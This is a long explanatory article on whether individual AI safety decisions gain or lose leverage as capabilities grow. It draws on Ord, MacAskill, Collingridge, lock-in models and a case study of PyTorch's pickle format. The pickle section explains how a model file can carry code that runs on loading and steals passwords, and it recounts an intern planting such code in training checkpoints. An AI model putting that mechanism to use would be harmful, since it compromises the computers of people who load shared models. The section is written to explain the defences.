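# Does the leverage of individual AI safety decisions rise or fall as capabilities grow?

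## What the leverage of a decision is and why it could change

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm through misuse, malfunction, or loss of human control. Much of this work consists of making decisions. A programmer chooses which checks a training tool runs by default. A company sets the conditions for releasing a model, and a parliament decides whether to make such conditions law. People can make these decisions early, while systems are weak and few others care, or late, when systems are strong and much depends on the result. Organizations have limited staff and each person has only one career, so it matters whether effort achieves more early or late.

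The leverage of a decision is the expected change it makes to the outcome per unit of effort spent on the decision. "Expected" means averaged over the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The change is counterfactual, meaning the difference between what happens with the decision and what would have happened without it. Leverage is separate from stakes, which are how much better or worse the outcome can be, whoever decides it.

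Legislators already face the problem of when to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the "evidence dilemma", in which a rule made too early may do nothing or even do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves societies exposed. This framing mostly concerns whether a decision is right. It leaves out what each choice takes to carry out and whether it lasts, and both can change which choice is better.

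### How a model comes into use, and who decides

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections, whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers run examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output differs from the target. The model's abilities come from these adjustments rather than being written in by hand.

Developers and hired data workers first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter it, when they can remove passages that contain dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, the model then learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Company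 leaders decide whether to pay for such a run, while research teams choose the software and methods. The same teams then shape the model's behaviour in post-training. They often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs developers want and penalises the ones they don't, so choosing what to reward is a safety decision even if nobody describes it as one.

Engineers then build the model into a product. They may add filters that block harmful requests, or software that turns the model into an agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Deployment means putting the finished system to use. A company can deploy internally, for its own staff, or externally, for customers, and the public knows much less about internal use. The form of an external release also determines how far the company can reverse it later. A developer can alter or withdraw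 a model that runs on computers it controls, but it cannot recall weights it has published for anyone to download.

Most of these decisions belong to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. These plans are largely voluntary, though a few legal regimes have begun to make parts of them mandatory. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model rated "Critical" for cybersecurity requires stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level. Later that month, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would require a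 formal decision during training, well before release. OpenAI describes its guidelines as initial and says it is still building towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries.

Governments can act on any of these steps. They can restrict access to chips or data, which mainly affects pre-training, or require tests and incident reports. Few are equipped to do all of this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) covers the public record of 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. It found most countries relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in evaluating systems and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. That figure is rough, because a public record can miss what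 officials do in private, but it suggests that in many countries people who get involved can still help write the basic rules.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

AI capabilities have grown so fast that evidence about them has gone out of date within a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research up to December 2025, says most experts agreed that AI could not work independently on projects lasting several days. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy.

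In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimated that the company's agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Outside research, OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

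These abilities affect leverage in two ways. Stronger systems can do more damage, which raises the stakes. They can also do part of the safety work themselves, so a given result takes less human effort. The most far-reaching case is automated research, in which AI systems propose, run and analyse experiments while people set aims and judge results.

### Why stakes can rise while leverage falls

A society's decisions often matter more when more depends on the outcome, but one person's decision may not, because rising stakes also attract other people, money and official attention.

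A small piece of mathematics shows how far this can go. In MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, the simplest case of diminishing returns has progress on a problem growing with the logarithm of the work done. If *W* is the work already done, one more person-year then adds an amount proportional to 1/*W*. Let the stakes double while the work done also doubles, and the value of the next person-year stays exactly where it was. If the work grows fivefold while the stakes double, that value falls to two fifths of its old level. The result depends on the assumption, though. Under linear returns, where the thousandth worker adds as much as the first, crowding costs nothing and leverage rises in step with the stakes. Which of these is closer to the truth differs between kinds of safety work. (The same three writers use "leverage" for something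 narrower: how much easier progress is at the current margin than on average over the whole problem.)

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill draws a related distinction between influence and importance. He defines one time as more influential than another if you would prefer to give an extra unit of resources to an altruist living then who cares about the very long-run future, on condition that the altruist spends it on direct work instead of investing it. This definition measures influence per person. MacAskill notes that the 20th century may have been more important than the 17th, but an altruist in the 17th could have had more direct impact because only about a fifth as many people were alive.

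The definition also includes knowledge. A hunter-gatherer might have been able to shape the whole human future with one act but had no way of knowing it. MacAskill (2020), who formalizes the idea in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, calls such a moment pivotal but not influential. In his example, spending a unit of resources correctly gains 1 and spending it incorrectly gains 0. Someone with a 60% chance of spending it correctly should pass it on to a later person with an 80% chance, even if doing so loses up to 0.2 units of value. MacAskill ties influence to people as well as dates, because a farmer in the Central African Republic lacks opportunities available to others alive in the same year. Likewise, the head of training at a frontier AI developer and a student in another country can face the same stakes on the same day with very different leverage.

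In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher then working at the same Oxford institute, identifies two gaps in this definition. One is that it doesn't specify whose beliefs should determine the "expected" good that a past person could do. Judged by present knowledge, people in the past had excellent options that they had no reason to choose. Mogensen proposes using the person's own beliefs to predict what they would have chosen had they tried to do the most good, then using ours to judge how well that choice would have turned out. The definition of leverage needs the same change, because an early decision-maker has to act on what is known at the time, though the consequences come later.

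Mogensen also objects that the line between direct work and investment is unclear. MacAskill counts time spent on winning new altruists as investment, yet seems to treat shaping a society's values as direct work. The line matters for comparisons over time because earlier people affect everything later people do, so they can be less influential only if much of that effect is excluded. Leverage, as defined here, includes all of it. If a researcher in 2018 trained five students who wrote the important safety tests of 2026, the students' work counts as an effect of the researcher's decision, to the extent that it would not have happened otherwise. MacAskill and Mogensen were arguing about whether the present is the most influential time in history, which is a larger question than which of two safety decisions does more per hour.

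### Three comparisons that people run together

"Early" and "late" can refer to moments in a single history. For example, a developer makes one decision in 2020 and another in 2030, and the consequences of the first affect the second. Between those dates, systems improve, researchers learn more, governments pass laws and competitors enter the field. Any of these changes could cause a difference in leverage between the two dates.

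A comparison of capability levels is narrower, because it covers only what changes when the systems themselves are stronger. Capability usually rises over time, but the two don't always move together. Two companies may have models of quite different strength in the same month, and a company that pauses training for a year holds its own capability still while researchers and regulators go on learning. The word "frontier" doesn't refer to a fixed level either. The World Internet Conference defines it by capability, without a set amount of computing power, and accepts that the boundary moves as the technology does. Some safety problems may appear only above a certain capability, in which case waiting teaches people little about them unless capability rises in the meantime.

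Leverage can also be compared across timelines, which are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level. A person choosing a strategy does not know which timeline is the real one. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario comes true, and tentatively estimates that different scenarios offer more leverage for different kinds of work. Someone who acts in December 2026 is acting about a year before full automation in the earliest scenario and 19 years before it in the latest. The claim that short timelines offer more leverage therefore does not imply that early decisions achieve more than late ones, because later work could still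 achieve more within any one timeline.

### A formula with invented numbers

It helps to write the pieces out. The following formula is this reference's own illustration and comes from no published model:

leverage = (chance of pushing the right way − chance of pushing the wrong way) × chance of adoption × share not undone by others × chance of lasting until it matters × stakes ÷ effort

The formula includes a subtraction because safety work can backfire. For simplicity, it assumes that a push in the wrong direction does as much harm as a push in the right direction does good. The "share not undone by others" leaves out any effect that rivals cancel. It also leaves out any effect that other people would have produced anyway, since only the counterfactual part counts.

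Suppose one person spends a year designing a safety test while systems are weak. The person knows little about what strong systems will be like, so the test, if it catches on, has a 60% chance of steering developers well and a 40% chance of steering them badly. But the field is small, and the test has a 50% chance of catching on. Years later, ten people spend a year on a test for strong systems. They know far more, so their test, if it catches on, has a 90% chance of steering developers well and a 10% chance of steering them badly. But they compete with many others for the attention of companies and governments. The stakes are 1 in both cases.

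| | Early decision | Late decision |
|---|---|---|
| Right way minus wrong way | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of adoption | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Share not undone by others | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of lasting until it matters | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected effect | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| Effort in person-years | 1 | 10 |
| Leverage per person-year | 0.005 | 0.0018 |

The late decision has 3.6 times the effect of the early one, but the early one has about 2.8 times the leverage. Two people can argue for a long time over which decision "matters more" if one means effect and the other means leverage. The early decision's higher leverage would imply that ten people should all have started early only if there had been ten early projects of the same quality to find.

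Even though AI is more dangerous later, the early and late decisions have the same stakes if both tests bear on the same eventual outcome, such as whether strong systems stay under human control. The decisions then differ in the chance that the early one still counts by that time. Stakes differ when the late decision can affect something that the early one could not affect at all. In this example, the late stakes would have to be about 2.8 times as large as the early stakes for the two decisions to have equal leverage.

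Multiplying factors in this way has a published precedent. MacAskill and colleagues split the value an event adds into significance (value per unit of time), persistence (how long the feature lasts) and contingency (how much of that duration is due to the event). In one of their examples, an event makes a feature last four periods instead of two, and the extra periods contribute 4.5 units each on average. The product is 4.5 × 4 × ½, or 9 units. They also warn that the expectation of a product is not usually the product of the expectations, and this applies here too. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, a test has a 0.9 chance of being adopted by the field and a 0.9 chance of lasting if adopted; in the other, both chances are 0.1. Each factor averages 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25, but the correct combined chance is 0.41. Adoption and survival often have common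 causes, so multiplying their averages can understate a decision's value. Estimating each factor on the assumption that the earlier ones have gone well avoids this error.

Other changes could also reverse the ranking in the table. The late decision would have more leverage if the early test's chance of lasting fell from 0.1 to below 0.036, if AI assistance cut the late project from ten person-years to fewer than 3.6, or if the late project's chance of adoption rose from 0.05 to above about 0.14. The early decision's leverage is most sensitive to its first factor. It would have been four times as high if the lone designer had known as much as the later team, and zero if the designer had been equally likely to steer developers well or badly. With worse odds, the year's work would have done harm.

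## What people know early and late, and what time adds to early effort

The early designer in that example lost most of the value of a year's work by not knowing what strong systems would be like. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) calls this kind of loss nearsightedness and weighs it against four effects that make early work worth more: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth. He writes about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, and AI is his main example.

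### Ord's five effects

Ord imagines a researcher who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that another part of the AI problem was more pressing, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. If she had waited, she could have chosen with a better idea of what mattered, so other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it comes.

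Ord found it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later. Early research, he says, can address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach to the right risk, duplicate what others will do, or require more effort because useful tools don't exist yet. He gives no calculation, but if each of these four problems removed 44% of the remaining value, about a tenth would be left.

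Course setting means changing the direction of later work. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should train people who can work on any risk. A correction made twenty years before the critical period redirects four times as many years of work as one made five years before it.

Self-improvement is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do. A student who gets a university degree early, for example, has more years to use it. Ord gives particular weight to anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse.

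Growth in money and membership increases the labour available later. Money invested at a real return of 3% a year buys twice as much work after about 23 years, and a movement can grow faster than that because recruits bring in others. Ord suggests that one early hour of movement building could produce a hundred extra hours later. That would take growth of about 26% a year for twenty years, whereas growth of 10% a year would produce about seven hours over the same period. He expects growth to level off once the people most inclined to join have joined, and he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

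Serial depth matters when each step of a task depends on the one before. No number of builders can put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research may work the same way. Ord was least certain about this effect, since the business examples he knew involved lead times of at most a couple of years.

Ord advised putting more of the following decade into growth, self-improvement and course setting, and leaving more of the research on specific risks for later. Money, skilled people and political influence stay useful when plans change, so nearsightedness reduces their value less. He thought early growth or course setting could plausibly produce ten times as much value, though he leaves the comparison unclear. If he meant ten times as much as late research, an hour spent on growth in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of research on specific risks.

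The advice also assumed there was plenty of time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. He concluded that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Better knowledge helps only if people can still act on it. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) traces this dilemma through later writing on innovation.

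Ord and Collingridge both expect information about a danger to improve as it gets closer. Collingridge adds that resistance to control also grows over time. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests his dilemma against forty years of regulation, describes how groups with an interest in a technology form around it and obstruct late attempts at control. Resistance can also build up without anyone intending it. In Collingridge's example, energy planners who fear a shortage build extra capacity, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the resulting rise in demand seems to prove the planners right.

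In the previous section's formula, nearsightedness lowers the net chance of pushing the right way, while resistance lowers a late decision's chance of adoption or raises the effort it takes. In the invented example, better knowledge made the late team's net chance of pushing the right way four times as high. If nothing else differed, the late decision would keep its advantage until resistance made the same change four times as hard to achieve.

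Late control has often worked. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired power generation in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, as controls tightened long after the industry was established. Regulators have done well where a new technology caused harm through familiar mechanisms, such as known pollutants, and where engineers had built precaution into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation. They have had more trouble with newly discovered causes of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. AI is more like these harder cases. According to the article, late control also counts as success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible damage comes first.

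Groups with an interest in AI have grown quickly. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, universities released most machine learning models in 2014, but companies released all but three of the dozens of significant ones in 2022. Private investment in 2022 was eighteen times its 2013 level. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, adds that rivalry between states worsens the Collingridge dilemma, because governments seek advantage in the name of security and learn less from each other's rules.

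As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge's remedy was to keep several technical options open, prefer choices with low fixed costs, and be wary of large systems that take years to build. This does not depend on predicting the harms. An early decision of this kind can have leverage even when the person making it knows very little, because it lets better-informed people change course later. Keeping a model's weights unpublished is one such decision. The drawback is that small, adaptable systems often give up economies of scale.

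### Whether late safety work is worth ten times more

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argued that safety researchers should avoid speeding up AI. It criticised the views of Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. One commenter, probably Christiano himself, replied that most of the safety community's work is at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe, but that the average gap is smaller. The tenfold figure is much like Ord's.

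The average early project can be worth much more than most early projects are. Suppose nine out of ten early projects are each worth 10% as much as a late project, and the other is worth three times as much as a late project. The average early project is then worth 39% as much as a late one. With these invented numbers, someone who could recognise the exceptional project in advance would do better to start early, and everyone else would do better to wait.

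The commenter valued late time more because safety investment and other preparations increase as the danger becomes immediate, and because safety research becomes much more useful. The first reason makes a late year more valuable because more people are working in it, but only the second raises each person's leverage. The commenter also thought it fairly likely that, in hindsight, really good safety work would seem to have begun only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks directly.

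Others have expected the same improvement. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarises conversations with four researchers, including Christiano, who were more hopeful about solving the problem later, when there would be more evidence about powerful systems. They also expected that evidence to persuade the wider machine learning community to work on it. If they were right, late work is more productive, but other people would have done much of it anyway. The interviewers had chosen researchers who were already optimistic, so these conversations are weak evidence of how common the view was.

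Early work gains value because fewer people are doing it. A commenter on Ord's essay pointed out in 2014 that people who join a growing field sooner do a larger share of the total work. Ord gives this more weight in *Broad timelines* (2026), where he writes that AI safety and governance are likely to be more neglected now than later, which multiplies the value of direct work done now. He does not estimate the multiplier. Under the logarithmic returns described in the previous section, if the field grew tenfold, one more year's work would be worth a tenth as much, which would cancel a tenfold gain from better knowledge.

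Ord and the 2023 commenter both based their tenfold figures on judgement rather than data. They belonged to overlapping circles that had discussed these questions for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies would be. Ord's later essay shows how much such estimates depend on which effects a person includes.

### A programme that failed and a method that lasted

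Two lines of research that began in 2017 provide a small test of the claims. In one, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, looked for new foundations for AI that would make systems easier to align. Its researchers avoided building on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that produces modern models. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that its executive director, Nate Soares, judged the project to have "largely failed". Neither he nor the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the project to keep it as their main effort.

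Soares could not tell whether the project had failed through poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Nearsightedness is another possible explanation, since the systems that came to dominate used the method MIRI had set aside. Soares also thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon human-level AI might arrive. This complicates Ord's point about serial depth. A long chain of research needs an early start, but if the final result is what counts, completing seven of ten steps before time runs out may be worth very little.

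MIRI continued some research after 2020, and some staff tried to rescue the 2017 projects. But in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it judged that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and made policy and communications a higher priority. Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had also closed its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the theory of agents and their reasoning.

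The institute could still use its money and reputation for the new plan, as one would expect from Ord's argument about general-purpose resources, but its people were harder to redirect. One reader of the 2024 update asked whether staff recruited for technical research could switch to work that needs quite different skills.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fared better. People compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict which outputs people prefer. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied RLHF to modern neural networks in 2017, and developers later used it widely to train chatbots. Unlike MIRI's project, it worked with existing kinds of learning systems, so it could improve as they did.

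A method can remain important even if its inventors had little leverage. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Christiano, who argued that RLHF became more important over time, but that it also became more certain that others would have developed it. If he is right, the early researchers mostly made RLHF arrive sooner. The post disputes how safe it is to assume this, because few people were working at the cutting edge and they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. Even an obvious idea might have gone undeveloped for some time.

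The post also treats the head start as a harm because it brings dangerous systems closer, and argues that small early gains in capability compound into much larger ones. Several commenters replied that this does not follow from exponential growth. If capability grows as *C*(*t*) = *C*₀*e*^(*kt*), multiplying it by *m* brings every later threshold forward by ln(*m*)/*k*, whether the jump comes early or late. A doubling, for example, brings each threshold forward by one doubling time. So if RLHF advanced the whole field by a month, it brought dangerous systems a month closer, and that harm has to be weighed against what safety researchers gained from it.

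The two cases support a narrower claim than Ord's. Early technical work keeps more of its value when researchers can test it on existing systems and later systems resemble those systems. Even then, early researchers deserve only part of the credit, because others would have done the same work a little later.

### Growth or research in the decade after 2014

Ord had recommended more growth. In January 2026, Toby Tremlett reintroduced Ord's essay to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. Tremlett asked whether the movement should have invested more in community growth over the past decade at the expense of research. Three people explained their answers. One, writing as Mjreard, was hesitant to be very confident but thought the movement lacked the talent and power needed to solve big problems, and that good growth efforts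 had repeatedly lost people and money. Ulf Graf suggested learning from the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre answered mainly on the basis of a belief that people who expect powerful AI soon had too much influence on the discussion.

Three comments are too few to measure anything reliably, and the question covered every cause the movement supports. Ord gives more concrete examples in *Broad timelines*. He writes that ten years earlier he did not know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill started in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, has more than 10,000 members. Ord picked two successes, one of which he helped to start. A fair test would also count the organisations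 that failed to grow, and estimate how many of the practitioners would have entered the field without Dafoe.

Drawing attention to a danger can also make it worse. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the dangers of advanced AI, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. People dispute whether that made the world safer, but few would expect a warning to lead to a new frontier developer. Transformer nonetheless criticises the safety community for working largely out of public view, which it says left a gap for industry lobbyists and others to fill.

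Growth also needs time to have an effect, and less time remains than Ord expected in 2014. His median date for AI powerful enough to transform the world is now 2038, close to the 2040 date for human-level AI in a survey he once cited. The milestones differ, but the wait has shrunk from about 26 years to 12. His 80% interval is 3 to 100 years, so he still sees a case for slow projects. A book, for example, might take five years to have an effect, but a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first reduces its expected value by only 20%.

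A commenter on *Broad timelines* put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%. If that event would make the book useless, the book's expected value falls by half. The same commenter argued that short timelines offer more leverage, partly because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. This is the same idea as Ord's nearsightedness, but used here as a reason to act now.

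In 2014 Ord accepted that some direct research might be needed early, to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter. Research can also win academic respect for a subject, and a movement that stays abstract for too long has trouble raising money and keeping its members. Ord saw no conflict with his main argument, because he counts the value of such research as course setting and growth. This makes the argument hard to refute, since almost any useful early research teaches somebody something. It is also open to Mogensen's doubt, from the previous section, about where direct work ends and investment begins.

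A commenter in 2014 made a stronger case for starting on the research itself. Interesting research is better than talk at attracting people who want to do research and not just discuss it. Concrete work also teaches things that planning can't, much as software developers learn by building something rough and revising it. Waiting is risky because a movement may disband or a person may lose interest before the better moment comes. Someone who is excellent at AI research but poor at persuasion should probably do the research.

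Others can learn less from early work when it is kept private. MIRI's leaders learned enough from their 2017 projects to change course, but they kept most of that research private by default. Outsiders could learn that it had largely failed, but much less about which ideas caused the failure.

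## Why early choices of machine learning tools persist, and when they do not

The hypothetical comparison of an early and a late safety test assumed that the early one had a 10% chance of lasting until it mattered. Nobody can look up that chance for a real decision, but the history of software gives some idea of it, because it records what became of many early choices. For example, a researcher may pick a file format in an afternoon, and other people may still be loading files in that format ten years later.

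Economists explain this kind of persistence by increasing returns. Each new user makes a tool more useful to the next one, who finds more tutorials, more colleagues who know it and more software that works with it. This can lead to path dependence, where the outcome depends on the order and timing of earlier choices as well as the merits of the options. The extreme case is lock-in, where reversing a choice would take more effort or money than anyone able to reverse it is willing to spend.

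### Two models of a head start

The simplest model of increasing returns is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The red share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, and its expected final value always equals the current share. Adding one red ball at the start therefore raises the expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3, or by 16.7 percentage points. Adding it when there are 50 balls of each colour raises the expected share from 1/2 to 51/101, or by about 0.5 points. With *n* balls in total, split evenly, an extra red ball raises the expected share by 1/(2(*n* + 1)), so its effect roughly halves each time the number of balls doubles.

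The economist Brian Arthur described a different pattern in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people choose one at a time between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also gains a little from each earlier user of the technology they choose. People follow their own preference while neither technology is far ahead. If A gets far enough ahead, the benefit of joining the majority outweighs even a preference for B, and everyone chooses A from then on.

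Suppose that lock-in happens when either tool leads by 20 users, and that both types of people arrive equally often. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. The chance that A wins from a lead of *k* is (20 + *k*)/40. Before lock-in, one extra user for A therefore raises that chance by 2.5 percentage points, whether that person is the third to arrive or the three-hundredth. An extra user after lock-in doesn't change it.

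| Users so far | Urn, evenly split | Arthur, contest still open | Chance it is still open | Arthur, planned from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 points | 2.5 points | 100% | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 91% | 2.3 points |
| 400 | 0.12 points | 2.5 points | 37% | 0.9 points |

The points are comparable, because the winner in Arthur's model takes nearly the whole market. In both models, acting early is better for someone who has to commit to a date in advance. The models differ for someone who can watch and wait. In the urn, each new ball reduces that person's influence. In Arthur's model, a person who checks once 400 users have chosen and finds the contest still open has lost nothing by waiting, though there was a 63% chance that it would already be closed.

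Lock-in in this model also becomes harder to reverse as A gains users. If A leads by 120, someone who wants to reopen the contest has to supply 101 users for B, and each further user of A raises that number by one.

### The argument about keyboards

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. He cited wartime US Navy experiments suggesting that typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work, but hardly anyone switched.

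Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that nobody had properly shown QWERTY to be worse. The Navy's study had weak controls, and Dvorak, who stood to gain from the result, was the Navy's expert on such questions. In a government test in 1956, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed about a month of daily training to regain their old speed. After that, they improved less than QWERTY typists who got the same extra practice.

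Their objection applies well beyond keyboards. A choice may persist because it was good, or because the alternatives were not good enough to justify switching. Liebowitz and Margolis later separated outcomes that people regret only in hindsight from outcomes that someone could have foreseen and avoided without too much expense or effort. An early decision-maker has leverage over the second kind, whereas nobody facing the first kind would have had a reason at the time to choose differently.

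### A file format that can run code

The use of pickle in machine learning meets this stricter test better than the keyboard does. Pickle is a module that comes with Python, the field's main programming language, and can save almost any object in a running program to a file. The file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include calls to other functions. Loading the file runs those calls.

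Hugging Face runs the largest site for sharing models, and its guide *Pickle Scanning* shows how simple an attack can be. The guide adds one command to a file that holds a message for a friend. When the friend loads the file, the command runs first, and then the message appears intact. This command only prints a taunt, but an attacker could insert one that steals passwords or takes over the computer.

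*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) dates public knowledge of the security danger of pickle files to 2011 at the latest, about five years before the first release of PyTorch, now the most popular library for building neural networks. PyTorch's developers still used pickle, which let a researcher save a half-finished experiment with one line of code, whatever the experiment contained. People began to share these files, and developers built other libraries around them. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls the danger "an acceptable risk when ML was still budding".

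Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains only a short header describing a model's weights, followed by the weights, so it has no code to run. Later that year PyTorch added an optional restricted loader, which still reads pickle files but blocks any function not on an approved list. Few people turned it on, which *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) attributes to worries about compatibility.

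PyTorch's developers began warning users in version 2.4 and made restricted loading the default in version 2.6, about two years after introducing it. *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced the new default, cited a recent attack at ByteDance, where an intern had disrupted large training runs, partly by planting code in saved copies of models. So the weakness could harm a company's own training as well as people who downloaded files from strangers. PyTorch described the new default as an important security improvement that would break backward compatibility.

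The old format, pickle, was still common at that point. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed Hugging Face ten times between January 2023 and March 2025, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In the last survey, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle file. People downloaded repositories with pickle files more than 2.1 billion times a month, and the number was rising.

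That figure overstates the exposure. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered a safetensors copy, and a person who downloads such a repository may never open the pickle file. Repositories that offered only pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded, had over 400 million downloads a month.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in only 9.3% of them. Kellas and colleagues' figure of 44.9% covered repositories of every age, so the difference doesn't measure a fall in a single year. A simpler explanation that fits both figures is that most publishers of new popular models have stopped using pickle, while the old files stay up.

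When all uploads are counted, however, and not just popular ones, pickle files outnumber safetensors files. Ohayon and colleagues report that in two recent quarters users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files to Hugging Face and about 900,000 safetensors files. Part of the difference may come from a widely used Hugging Face library that automatically saves the settings of each training run as a pickle, even if the model's weights are in another format. A default like this can keep an old format in use after developers have deliberately switched to a new one.

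In 2025, Kellas and colleagues called pickle the de facto standard for exchanging models. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* used the same phrase for safetensors. Both descriptions are defensible, depending on whether one counts the formats already in use or those that publishers of major models now choose. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), the library's save command still writes pickle by default, although Hugging Face and the PyTorch team are working on using safetensors there too.

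### What an earlier change would have cost

By a rough estimate from published figures, waiting two years to make PyTorch's restricted loader the default at least doubled the number of popular repositories it broke. Kellas and colleagues inspected 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% contained a model the restricted loader would reject. If the same share held for all 4,553 popular pickle-only repositories in March 2025, the new default affected about 700 of them. In January 2023 there were only 2,296 popular repositories of any kind. Even if all of them had been pickle-only, the same failure rate would have affected about 350. In 2017, when few people shared PyTorch models publicly, there would have been hardly any old files to break.

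Some people who faced breakage undid the change. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, switched restricted loading off so that their models, one of which had more than a million downloads, would keep working. Users of such libraries have to rely on scanners that look for suspicious instructions. In tests by Qin et al., the scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Kellas et al., Ohayon et al. and Qin et al. have each built tools to detect malicious models more accurately, but a different default would have made most of this skilled work unnecessary.

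The late repair was also imperfect. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that before version 2.10 an attacker could craft a file that corrupted memory under the restricted loader and possibly run code. The flaw's severity score is 8.8 out of 10.

An early change might also have made PyTorch less appealing, because it was competing with an established rival for researchers who valued convenience. If fewer of them had adopted it, the safer default would have protected fewer people. This loss would probably have been small, since most people only need to save a model's weights, which mikaylagawarecki expected the restricted loader to handle without trouble, and the minority with unusual files could have switched the restriction off.

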